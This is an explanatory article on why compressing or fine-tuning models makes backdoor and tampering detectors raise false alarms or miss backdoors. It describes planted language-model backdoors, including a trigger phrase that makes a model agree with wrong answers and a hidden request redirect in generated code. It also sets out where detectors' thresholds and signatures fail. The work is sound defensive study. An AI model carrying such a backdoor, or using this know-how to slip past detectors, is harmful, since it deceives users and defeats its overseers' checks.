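# When quantization, pruning, distillation and fine-tuning set off backdoor and tampering detectors

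## What do these detectors look for, and what counts as a false alarm?

A backdoor detector is a program that examines a machine-learning model for hidden behaviour that somebody planted in it. A tampering detector only checks whether a model is still the one its owner approved. Both compare the model with something normal, such as the approved file, a set of harmless models, or the way a network usually reacts to ordinary inputs. But engineers routinely compress models to save memory and train them further on their own data, and these steps change the same numbers that the detectors read, even when nobody has attacked the model. As a result, a detector can flag a harmless model, which is a false alarm (a false positive), or pass a model that contains a backdoor, which is a miss (a false negative).

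Suppose a company's security staff approve an open language model and record a hash of its file, a short fingerprint of the contents. An engineering team downloads the model, stores its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) in 4 bits each instead of 16 so that it fits on one graphics card, and trains it for an afternoon on the company's support documents. The team runs a scanner before release, and it flags the model. Nobody attacked the model, but its file did change, so whether the flag is a false alarm depends on whether the team takes it to mean an attack or only a change.

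### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. Khilar trained an open language model to answer questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In an eighth of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question and rewrote the answer to agree with the user. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the finished model answers Lima, but it agrees on Quito if "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question. The trigger works nearly every time, and the model's accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, the same as a model without the backdoor.

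Ordinary testing is very unlikely to find the phrase. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases of that length.

Backdoors are also called trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a multi-year research programme of the US intelligence community, defines a trojan as a backdoor that somebody embeds on purpose.

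### Four ordinary changes to a model

Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, and sometimes also the activations, which are the intermediate values a network computes while it processes an input. In the simple scheme that Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, set out, software picks a step size *s*, divides every weight *w* by it, rounds to the nearest whole number and keeps that number:

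Q(w) = s · round(w / s), with s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1) for b bits.

Eight bits can represent 256 values, and four bits can represent 16. A quantized model needs less memory and runs faster, and the common methods require no retraining.

Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole neurons, on the assumption that the network hardly needs them. The pruned network is smaller and, on suitable hardware, runs faster. Defenders also use pruning to repair backdoored networks, as in Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that barely activate on clean inputs because they may serve only the backdoor.

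Distillation trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of an existing one. People use it because the small model keeps much of the large one's skill but costs much less to run. The new model has its own weights, and where its layers differ in shape from the old ones, one set of weights can't be subtracted from the other.

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new data, to teach it a task, a house style or a body of documents. It can change all the weights, or leave them unchanged and train a small set of added matrices called an adapter, commonly LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch. Khilar also used it to install the backdoor above, so knowing only that a model was fine-tuned is weak evidence about whether it has a backdoor.

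Models with such a history are the norm on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) maps which models there descend from which. On 3 February 2026, the map held 61,386 base models, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 270,177 adapters and 124,908 quantized copies, or about ten derived models for every base model. It does not list pruned or distilled models separately. These figures are almost certainly too low for the whole platform, because the map includes only models with a recorded relative. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), fewer than 30% of models on the platform have a listed parent. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) collected 2,942,466 public model records there.

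People use these copies as well as upload them. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied the platform's most downloaded models and found that quantized models accounted for 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 1.1% in 2023, and models with adapters or similar light fine-tuning accounted for 8.8%. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models, often by quantizing them, made up more than 22% of recent downloads.

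Changes to a model can accumulate as developers build on one another's versions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces 146 descendants of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, in a family tree spanning five generations. Developers made eighteen of them directly from the original, thirteen by quantizing it and five by fine-tuning it. Later generations included further fine-tunes and copies. Alibaba's Qwen family is much larger, with more than 113,000 derivatives by Hugging Face's count (2026).

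A team that approves a model as "the original" may therefore well be approving somebody else's alteration. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traces about 90% of 109,211 models to 161 base models, but 42.8% of all the base models in its data are themselves fine-tunes of other models. Model descriptions are unlikely to help much. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's description is about half as long as its parent's, and that roughly 30% of derived models have a description whose wording marks it as automatically generated.

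### Four families of detector

Detectors differ most usefully in what they read: the model's responses to trial inputs, its weights, its activations, or the identity of the file.

Trigger searches try to reconstruct an input pattern that forces a suspicious output. Neural Cleanse, the best known for image classifiers, takes each class in turn (each traffic sign, say) and looks for the smallest change that makes the network assign any image to that class. It treats a class as suspicious if the change needed is far smaller than for the rest, because a backdoor acts as a shortcut into that class. Trigger searches need a lot of computation, but Reese and colleagues judge them arguably the most successful approach in their programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger.

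Weight comparisons do not require running the suspect model. In the simplest kind, the auditor subtracts the trusted model's weights from the suspect's and examines the difference. Tampering should appear as an unusually strong change for a few tokens or in a few directions, beyond what the stated task would explain. Khilar's method measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, and for the model above it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152. Reese and colleagues found that such methods were fast and worked best on smaller models with a reference set available, but degraded badly on large, complex networks.

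Activation-based detectors run the model and record what happens inside. Two older methods, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, record a network's activations on a set of examples, some of which may carry the trigger, and their expected signature is that the poisoned examples form a cluster of their own or stand out along one main direction. Model diffing runs two related models, usually a fine-tune and its base, on the same text and compares their activations or learned features. Here the sign of tampering is a consistent shift towards something the fine-tuning had no reason to teach. For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, put it, a good method should return a list of words with "whale" at the top. (They use "model diffing" more broadly, for comparisons of weights and output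 probabilities as well.)

Integrity checks test only whether a model differs in any way from the approved version. The check may be a file hash, a fragile watermark (a mark that any later modification should break) or a comparison of outputs on a fixed list of questions. A hash is the strictest because changing one bit of the file changes the hash, so quantizing, pruning or fine-tuning a model in place will always trip it. A hash mismatch doesn't show what changed or why.

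### Thresholds, error rates and reference sets

Most detectors compute a score and flag a model if the score crosses a threshold. Pandey and Ye, for example, turned Fine-Pruning into a detector that flags a model as suspect if more than 0.1% of its neurons are dormant on clean data. This rule makes sense for an unmodified network, but a harmless model will exceed the threshold if a team prunes it by zeroing 1% of its neurons and leaves them in place. Raising the threshold would prevent this false alarm, but the detector would miss more backdoors.

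At a given threshold, a detector's true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of clean models it flags. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) measured both rates on hundreds of code-writing fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, a small open model from Google. In the backdoored ones, a secret phrase makes the generated code send web requests to a host ending in ".invalid" instead of the intended one ending in ".test". A script condenses the weight changes from fine-tuning into one page of text. A large language model then reads the page, together with a brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change, and gives a score from 0 to 100. The detector flags any model that scores above 50.

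| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 47 backdoored models | 40 (correct) | 7 (misses) |
| 320 clean models | 7 (false alarms) | 313 (correct) |

The true-positive rate is 40/47, or 85%, and the false-positive rate is 7/320, or 2.2%. The two rates have different denominators, so one can't substitute for the other. The share of a detector's flags that are wrong also depends on what share of the models it scans are backdoored. Many studies report only one of the two rates. Pandey and Ye define both, then measure how quantization affects the detection of backdoored models. This provides evidence about missed backdoors but doesn't show how often the same detectors would flag a clean model after quantization.

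Where does a threshold come from? Often from a clean reference set, a group of models known to be harmless that shows how much normal models vary. Khilar found such a set indispensable. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model ranked the vocabulary in much the same order (a correlation of 0.78), so most of what the raw measurement picked up belonged to the base model and had nothing to do with any backdoor. Khilar therefore converts each token's raw score σ into a standard score,

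z = (σ − μ) / s,

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score across comparisons between clean fine-tunes. A high z means that the token stands out in this fine-tune in particular. Without this step the method recovered no triggers.

A reference set also defines what counts as normal, and that definition can be too narrow. When Khilar ran the detector on six clean models whose training recipe (the learning rate, number of steps and other settings) differed from that of the reference set, it flagged two of them. When every weight difference was rescaled to a common size, both false alarms disappeared and the detector still caught every backdoor. Bulut's 2.2% comes from the easier situation, in which the clean reference models and the models under review shared one recipe, and Bulut did not test reference models with a different recipe. The team with the support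 documents quantized its model first and chose its own settings, so it can't assume the 2.2% applies to its model.

### Changed, unusual, malicious

People read a flag as evidence that the model changed, that the change is unusual, or that the change is malicious. Comparing the model with the approved file is enough to show that it changed. To call the change unusual, an auditor needs a reference set, and the answer holds only relative to that set. Whether the change is malicious depends on what the new behaviour does and whether anyone asked for it, and the weights don't record whether anyone asked.

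Bulut's experiment separates the last two claims. The reviewing model flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models when its brief did not mention any change of host. It flagged one of the same 47 when the brief described the redirect as intended, as it might be if a company were moving its code to a new internal domain. Only the brief differed between the runs; the weights were identical, and the redirect was just as unusual compared with the clean reference models. A detector that reads only weights would have to return the same result for both cases, so it would be wrong about one of them.

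Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that comparing a fine-tuned model with its base cannot by itself show whether a method has detected the backdoor or only the fine-tuning. So for every backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their weight-based methods had ranked the trigger first or second in several backdoored models, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control. The method had correctly found a phrase that fine-tuning made the model sensitive to. Flagging the control on that basis would have been a false alarm, because the phrase does not activate a backdoor there.

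Some cases are hard to classify even when the claims are kept separate. Reese and colleagues report that models nobody attacked often learn shortcuts from their training data, such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds, and that an attacker could exploit these "natural trojans" much like planted ones. A trigger search that finds one has found a real weakness, but the result is still a false alarm if it is taken as evidence of tampering.

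The flag on the company's model is correct as a report of change, because the model's hash no longer matches the approved one. If the scanner also compared the weights with a reference set of full-precision fine-tunes, the model may well fall outside their range, and flagging that would also be correct. As a report of an attack, the flag is a false alarm. Published false-alarm rates for backdoor detectors usually count this last kind of error, whereas a hash check that flags a quantized copy has made no error.

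The team still can't dismiss the flag just because it knows it quantized and fine-tuned the model. Those steps explain the new hash, but somebody could also have put poisoned examples in the support documents. A matching hash wouldn't have cleared the model either, since the backdoor could have been in the file when the security staff approved it. Pandey and Ye also point to earlier attacks in which a backdoor stays inactive until somebody quantizes the model, so the team could activate one itself through a step it meant to be harmless.

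## How far does each transformation move a model's weights and outputs?

A common yardstick for the size of a change is the weight difference as a share of the original weights:

relative change = ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖.

Here W and W′ are the weights before and after the transformation, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A relative change of 1% means the weights have moved by about a hundredth of their typical size. By this measure, quantization changes a model's weights more than light fine-tuning does, even though quantization is meant to preserve the model's behaviour.

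### Quantization

The rounding rule from the previous section moves each weight to the nearest multiple of the step size s, so no weight moves by more than s/2. If the distribution of the weights is smooth on the scale of s, the error is about equally likely to fall anywhere between −s/2 and s/2. Averaging the squared error over that interval gives s²/12, so the root-mean-square error is s/√12, or about 0.29s.

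Suppose the weights follow a Gaussian distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, and the largest lies 4.5σ from zero, which is about right for a matrix of 150,000 weights. At 8 bits, the step size s is the largest weight divided by 127 (2⁷ − 1), or 0.035σ. The typical error is 0.010σ, a relative change of about 1%. At 4 bits, only seven steps cover the same distance, so s grows to 0.64σ and the relative change to about 19%.

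Real weights include more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. In *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025) found this in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and modelled its weights with a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. Under that distribution, the largest of 150,000 weights would lie closer to 9σ from zero. Because the largest weight sets the step size for every weight that shares its scale, the 8-bit error would almost double, to about 2%.

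Quantizers limit this damage by giving each small group of weights its own scale. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) describes groups of 128 as the production standard for 4-bit models. The largest of 128 Gaussian weights typically lies about 2.8σ from zero, so the 4-bit error falls from 19% to about 12%. The asymmetric rule in that paper, s = (max − min)/15, uses all sixteen values and lowers the error to about 10%. Shrinking the groups further helps less, and groups of 16 with the symmetric rule would give about 9%. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format uses groups of 16, and storing the extra scales takes half a bit per weight. The format spaces its permitted values unevenly, so the formula is only a rough guide there.

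Some quantization methods allow a larger weight error to keep a layer's output closer to the original. GPTQ, a widely used method, looks for quantized weights Ŵ that minimise ‖XŴ − XW‖², the change in a layer's output on sample inputs X. On a fixed grid, rounding each weight to the nearest permitted value gives the smallest possible weight error, so GPTQ's weight error is at least as large. An auditor who measures only weights may therefore rate a GPTQ copy as more altered than a rounded copy, even when the GPTQ copy's outputs are closer to the original's.

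Rounding also sets every weight within s/2 of zero to zero. In the Gaussian example, this affects about 1.4% of the weights at 8 bits and a quarter at 4 bits (16% with groups of 128). An unpruned model can therefore look partly pruned after 4-bit quantization.

Converting a model from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which developers usually publish open models, typically changes its weights by about 0.15%. Bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits of each number, so its permitted values are 2⁻⁷ apart between 1 and 2, twice as far apart between 2 and 4, and so on. For a weight of size m · 2^k, with m between 1 and 2, the typical rounding error is 2^k · 2⁻⁷/√12, or 0.0023 · 2^k. Since m is typically about 1.5, this error is about 0.15% of the weight.

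### How that compares with fine-tuning

Khilar's clean fine-tunes, which stayed in 32-bit precision, moved the matrices that the detector reads by only 0.06–0.11% of their norm. Even converting a model to bfloat16 moves its weights further than that. Eight-bit rounding moves them by about 1%, roughly ten times as far as the fine-tuning did, and four-bit rounding with groups of 128 moves them about a hundred times as far or more.

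The tenfold figure applies to light training. Khilar made six passes over some 1,400 short examples about capital cities, on models of at most half a billion parameters. Companies train their released chat models much more heavily. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight base models with their developers' instruction-following versions. The relative change in the weights was 0.6% for Mistral-7B-v0.3, 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 4.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.6% for Llama-3.2-1B. Eight-bit rounding therefore changes the weights about as much as Mistral's post-training did, but far less than Meta's post-training changed its 1B model.

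Harmless training can move a model further still. In Wang's measurements, Alibaba's coding and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5, trained on large specialised corpora, lie 30–83% away from their base models. The distance can also vary between releases from one company. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.1 had moved 14% from its base, over twenty times as far as the instruction-tuned version of v0.3 had moved from its own.

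The size of a fine-tuning update depends heavily on how long the training ran. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on several kinds of text. Training on Python code produced an update with a norm of 6.3 after 680 steps and 10.1 after 1,820 steps. Instruction data gave 10.4 after 1,840 steps, so most of the apparent gap between code and instructions came from the number of steps. *NormTune* (2026) found that LoRA and two similar adapter methods changed the weights much less than full fine-tuning did on reasoning tasks, especially in the early layers, which are the ones Khilar's detector reads.

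Rounding to the storage format can erase a small update. A bfloat16 weight changes only if the update moves it more than halfway to the next permitted value, which takes a shift of about 0.2–0.4% of the weight's size. In Altaf's first training runs, which kept the weights in bfloat16 throughout, 77–98% of the weights never changed. Altaf also compared the versions of OLMo 2 1B that the Allen Institute for AI released after each stage of training, and found that 39% of the weights were identical before and after preference training, and 52% before and after reinforcement learning. Both stages moved the weights by less than half a percent, compared with 9.8% for the instruction training before them. An auditor who finds thousands of unchanged weights may therefore be seeing the effect of rounding rather than an attacker's carefully limited edit.

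### Equal size, different shape

An auditor can't safely ignore a weight difference just because it is smaller than rounding error, since a weight matrix can change by the same amount in very different ways. Rounding errors in neighbouring weights are nearly independent, so they move the matrix a little in every direction. Training adds up thousands of steps that partly point the same way, so it moves the matrix further in some directions than in others.

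A measure called stable rank captures the contrast. Any matrix is a sum of separate directions with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, its singular values, and the stable rank of an update ΔW is

‖ΔW‖² / σ₁².

The stable rank of an update is 1 if a single direction accounts for all of it, and about n/4 if the update is pure noise in a square n × n matrix. In Altaf's instruction fine-tune of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the update had a stable rank 4.5 times lower than noise of the same shape. Its strongest direction accounted for 4.2% of the squared norm, compared with 0.6% for noise. On a second small model, SmolLM2-360M, the figures were 8.3% and 0.5%.

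Most of the squared norm of these updates, however, was spread across many weak directions, and by a plain count of directions the updates looked almost as complex as noise. A LoRA adapter is simpler by construction, because an adapter of rank 16 can change a matrix in at most 16 directions.

Rounding spreads a matrix's strength more evenly across its directions. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, prove that uniform rounding raises the stable rank of token embeddings and training gradients whose singular values fall off steadily, because the noise keeps the smallest singular values from getting too close to zero. The same reasoning should apply to weight matrices, as long as their rounding errors are close to independent.

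A light fine-tune's update is more concentrated in its strongest direction than 8-bit rounding error is, but not by enough to make up for its smaller size. With Khilar's update size of about 0.1% and the shape Altaf measured on Qwen, the fine-tune's strongest direction has a strength of 0.1% × √0.042, or about 0.02% of the matrix norm. The same calculation for 8-bit rounding gives 1% × √0.006, or nearly 0.08%. Subtracting a full-precision base model from an 8-bit copy of a light fine-tune will therefore show mainly rounding error, even in the strongest directions.

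Rounding errors and trained updates also act differently on inputs. If the entries of a rounding error E are independent and have typical size ε, then for an input vector x the length of Ex is close to ε√m · ‖x‖, where m is the number of rows in E. This length hardly depends on the direction of x, so rounding disturbs all tokens with vectors of the same length by about the same amount. A trained update acts much more strongly on some tokens than on others, and Khilar's trigger ranking relies on this pattern.

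A concentrated update is still not evidence of an attack. Altaf's Wikipedia, Python and instruction fine-tunes of Qwen had almost identical stable ranks. The most concentrated updates came from training on Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled, where a single direction held 9% of the update's squared norm on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2. The section on weight statistics covers how often detectors mistake such updates for backdoors.

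The direction of a change also affects behaviour. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B solved 59.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. When Altaf added random noise of the same size as Alibaba's real post-training update, accuracy fell to 4–5%. With the real update, the model scores 64.5%, though with a different prompt format. When Altaf kept the real update's strengths but randomised their directions, accuracy was 5.8%.

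Khilar found the reverse at a far smaller scale. Adding noise of about 0.1% to thirteen layers of eight backdoored models left every backdoor working. Adding part of the update from a harmless fine-tune, scaled to the same size, to the same layers broke the backdoor in four of the eight. This is probably because a small amount of noise cancels out across thousands of weights, while a trained update pushes consistently in one direction. Noise at the scale of full post-training is probably too large to cancel.

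### Pruning

Pruning usually removes the weights closest to zero, which contribute least to the norm. If the weights are Gaussian and the pruner zeroes a share p of them, the cutoff lies t standard deviations from zero, and the share of the squared norm that disappears is

p − 2t · φ(t),

where φ is the standard bell curve. The relative change is the square root of that share.

| Share of weights zeroed | Cutoff (standard deviations) | Relative change |
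|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.07% |
| 10% | 0.13 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 27% |
| 90% | 1.64 | 75% |

Zeroing 1% of a matrix's weights moves it about as far as one of Khilar's fine-tunes, and zeroing half of them moves it further than 4-bit rounding. The difference between the pruned and original matrices is easy to recognize because it equals minus the old weight at every pruned position and exactly zero everywhere else. Engineers commonly train the model again afterwards to recover lost accuracy, which adds an ordinary fine-tuning update to that difference.

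Removing whole neurons changes a layer's matrix much more than zeroing the same number of scattered small weights, because a neuron's incoming weights include large ones as well as small ones. If 1% of a layer's neurons are removed and their weights are of average size, the matrix loses 1% of its squared norm, a relative change of √0.01, or 10%. Zeroing the same number of scattered small weights would change it by 0.07%. In practice pruners choose weak neurons, so the change from removing neurons is smaller than 10%.

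The effect of removing a neuron depends on how the software removes it. If the software zeroes the neuron's incoming weights and bias but keeps its place in the matrix, the neuron stays inactive, as in the earlier Fine-Pruning example. If the software deletes the neuron, the matrix shrinks, and an auditor must work out which rows are missing before subtracting the new matrix from the original.

### Distillation

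If a distilled student starts from random weights, the difference between its weights and its teacher's is not meaningful, even when the two models have the same shape. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so swapping two neurons together with all their connections changes the weight matrices but not the function the network computes. Nothing makes two networks trained from different random starts arrive at the same order, or even at matching neurons.

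Wang showed that reordering a model's neurons can make its weights look like those of an unrelated model while barely changing its outputs. Wang randomly shuffled the 8,960 neurons in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, along with their connections. The block's outputs stayed the same to within about 0.00001, but the cosine similarity between its weights and those of the instruction-tuned version (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. For two matrices of equal norm, a similarity of zero means a relative change of √2, or 141%.

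The difference between two unrelated models can look like an ordinary fine-tuning update. Altaf found that the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B has a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main published version of its base model. Its real parent was an intermediate checkpoint published on a separate branch, with a similarity of 0.995. Yet the difference from the wrong parent was 4.4 times more concentrated than noise, almost the same as the difference from the right one. The shape of the update would not have revealed the mistake, but cosine similarity does, and it takes almost no computation.

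When the student starts from the teacher's weights, at least some of the two models' weights can be compared meaningfully. If the student keeps the teacher's full architecture, distillation is a form of fine-tuning that uses the teacher's outputs as training targets, and the weight difference is as meaningful as for any other fine-tune. If the student copies only some of the teacher's layers, an auditor can compare those layers with their originals, although they may come to function differently in the new network.

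A student that starts as an exact copy of its teacher and trains only to match it should not change. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the standard loss function in PyTorch, the most common software for training neural networks. Rounding errors in the loss moved the student away from its teacher, and in the worst case the two disagreed on 97% of top predictions. The learning rate was high, so this is a stress test and not a typical result, but it shows that a distilled copy can drift for purely numerical reasons.

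Training a student to match the teacher's outputs also leaves its internal activations largely unconstrained. The usual training target doesn't require a particular neuron, or even a particular layer, to behave like its counterpart in the teacher. A detector that learned what normal activations look like from the teacher is therefore being applied to a different network when it checks a freshly initialised student.

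### Activations

For quantization, the weight error gives a first estimate of how far activations move. If rounding changes a layer's weights W by an error E, its output for an input x changes from Wx to Wx + Ex. For an input in an average direction, the relative change in the output is as large as the relative error in the weights, so one layer's output moves by about 1% at 8 bits and by 10–19% at 4 bits. The shift is smaller for inputs that the layer amplifies strongly, and methods like GPTQ reduce it further by minimising it directly.

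Later layers then receive inputs that have already shifted. Wang studied this effect in fine-tuning by putting base-model blocks into two instruction-tuned Qwen models and measuring how the discrepancy in activations changed from layer to layer. The discrepancy changed by a factor of 0.7 to 2.2 per layer through the middle of the network, but jumped at the first layer and again in the last two to six. If other transformations behave similarly, harmless changes are largest near the output, where detectors such as Activation Clustering read activations.

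Some schemes round the activations as well as the weights. This is harder because, as Egiazarian and colleagues note, a few activations in language models are up to a hundred times larger than average. If one 8-bit scale has to cover a value that large, the step between levels is 100/127, or 0.79 times the average activation, and anything smaller in magnitude than 0.39 times the average rounds to zero. That would include about a quarter of the ordinary activations if they follow a bell curve. Rotating the activations first, or giving small groups their own scales, avoids most of this loss.

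### Outputs

For outputs, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If P(v) is the original model's probability for token v and Q(v) the altered model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · ln(P(v) / Q(v)),

summed over the vocabulary. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and with the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the original gives the likelier one 90% and the altered model gives it 77%, the divergence is about 0.057 nats. If the altered model gives it only 28%, the divergence is about 0.85.

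Those two cases are close to the values in a control experiment. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, twice on Wikipedia text, for one pass each time, changing only the random seed. On eight test prompts, the two harmless fine-tunes differed by 0.0566 nats on average, with individual prompts between 0.030 and 0.103. The base model and the fine-tune differed by 0.862 nats, about fifteen times as much.

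The choice of reference model therefore matters a great deal. An output check that compares a fine-tune with its base will show a large shift even if the training was harmless, and we should not expect zero shift between independently trained fine-tunes. Tanveer counted a change as stealthy if its divergence was below 0.01 on every prompt, a criterion the second harmless seed would fail on all eight prompts.

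A backdoored model's divergence can fall above or below these values. Tanveer planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion parameters, by altering about 0.0002% of the parameters, and the average divergence on the same kind of prompts was 0.000015. A version of GPT-2 that Tanveer deliberately modified had a divergence of 0.926, only slightly above the harmless fine-tune's 0.862. The Phi-2 and GPT-2 figures come from different models, so their ratio isn't precisely meaningful, and the control covers one pair of seeds. Even so, the size of the output shift didn't separate the attacks from ordinary training here.

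Quantized models can shift a great deal while their test scores barely move. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, quantized five language models to between 8 and 2 bits and tested them on four sets of questions. They measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|.

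For Teuken-7B, a European multilingual model, simple 4-bit rounding lowered accuracy on one question set only from 68.9% to 68.7%, but 4.84% of the answers (about 89 of 1,838) changed between right and wrong. The total variation distance was 0.560. By Pinsker's inequality, KL divergence is at least twice the square of this distance, so the average divergence was at least 0.63 nats, the same order of magnitude as the divergence between GPT-2's base and fine-tuned versions.

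Other 4-bit and near-4-bit schemes shift outputs much less. Qamar and colleagues found that a mixed scheme, which keeps more bits for sensitive layers, generally shifted outputs less than uniform 4-bit rounding at a similar file size. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) compressed Qwen3-8B to an average of 5.7 bits per weight and ran it on text the original model had generated. It then checked at every position whether both models gave the highest probability to the same next token. On one text of 364 tokens, they agreed at all but 13 positions (96.4%). An auditor therefore needs to know the bit width, method and group size to predict how far quantization will shift a model's outputs.

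The measured divergence also depends on the position in the text. Teuken's figure comes only from the first token after each question's prompt, where a base model may have many plausible ways to begin. Earlier studies reviewed in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) found that quantization lowers confidence most where the model was already unsure, and that the largest divergences occur where the original spreads its probability over many tokens. A quantized copy will therefore look closer to the original on prompts with obvious continuations than on open-ended ones.

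KL divergence can be unreliable when two models are nearly identical. It shrinks with the square of the difference between them, so it becomes a tiny remainder left after larger terms cancel. Yang and colleagues found that PyTorch's results become noise once the true value approaches the rounding error of the number format, about 0.00000006 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.0005 in 16-bit. Some results were negative, which is mathematically impossible, and the standard advice to replace those with zero makes two different models look identical. Tanveer's GPT-2 values are far above both of these values, but the Phi-2 value of 0.000015 would be lost in 16-bit arithmetic.

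### Which detector signatures the changes resemble

The table combines the estimates above with published measurements. Its last column is inferred from the data each kind of detector uses, so it lists resemblances to backdoors or tampering, not measured false alarms.

| Transformation | Relative weight change | Structure of the difference | Signature it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion from 32-bit to bfloat16 | About 0.15% | Noise in proportion to each weight; can erase small updates | A changed file; unchanged weights that suggest a selective edit |
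| 8-bit quantization, one scale per matrix | About 1–2% | Noise in all directions | A weight difference larger than the reference set allows |
| 4-bit quantization | About 10–19% for Gaussian weights | Noise, few distinct values, many zeros | An outlying weight difference; shifted activations and outputs |
| Pruning of small weights | 0.07% if 1% go, 27% if half go | Exact zeros; other weights unchanged | An edit limited to selected weights |
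| Zeroing of whole neurons | Up to about 10% if 1% go | Blank rows | Dormant neurons, which Fine-Pruning treats as suspect |
| Light full fine-tuning | 0.06–0.11% | A few strong directions and a long tail | Tokens or directions that stand out, as a trigger would |
| Full post-training by a developer | 0.6–16% | A few strong directions and a long tail | Strong directions together with a large output shift |
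| LoRA fine-tuning | Smaller than full fine-tuning in the same setting | No more directions than the adapter's rank | A concentrated, planted-looking update |
| Distillation from a random start | Not meaningful; subtraction gives about 141% at equal norm | No shared neuron order | A replaced model; unfamiliar activations |
| Distillation from the teacher's weights | Depends on the training, as for fine-tuning | Similar to fine-tuning if the shape stays the same | The same signatures as fine-tuning |

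## Do trigger searches flag clean models, and what does compression do to them?

Trigger searches often flag clean models that nobody has compressed. In one experiment, the best-known trigger search also stopped working on 8-bit copies of two backdoored models, even though trigger searches don't measure how far a model's weights have moved and so might be expected to tolerate compression and fine-tuning better than weight comparisons do.

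### How Neural Cleanse reaches a verdict

Neural Cleanse needs the model and a few clean images, but no trusted original. For each class k it looks for a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern δ, which supplies the replacement. Stamping them on an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The goal is the smallest stamp that makes the network f put every test image in class k. A program can't easily enforce "every image", so it minimises a sum of two terms instead:

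L(f(x′), k) + λ · ‖m ⊙ δ‖₁.

The first term is large when the network puts stamped images in other classes. The second is the total size of the stamp, multiplied by a small constant λ. The program computes the gradient of this sum, which is how much the sum would change if each pixel of the stamp changed slightly, and then adjusts the stamp by a small step in the direction that lowers the sum. Pandey and Ye took 1,000 such steps for each class.

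The search produces one stamp size per class. To decide whether a size is unusually small, the program takes the median size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. The anomaly index of class k is

(median − size of k) / (1.4826 · MAD),

and the usual rule flags the model if any class has an index above 2. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a Gaussian distribution.

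Pandey and Ye report stamp sizes for a backdoored classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The backdoor's target class needed a stamp of size 215.6. The median was 282.1 and the MAD 15.4, so the index is 66.5 / 22.8, or 2.9, and Neural Cleanse flags the model.

The rule makes one comparison per class but gives one verdict per model, so a model with more classes has more chances to fail. A Gaussian value falls more than two standard deviations below the centre with probability 0.0228. If the sizes for K clean classes were independent and Gaussian, at least one class would cross the threshold with probability

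1 − (1 − 0.0228)^K.

| Number of classes | Chance that a clean model is flagged at threshold 2 | Threshold that would hold the chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 2.32 |
| 10 | 21% | 2.57 |
| 25 | 44% | 2.87 |
| 43 | 63% | 3.04 |
| 100 | 90% | 3.28 |

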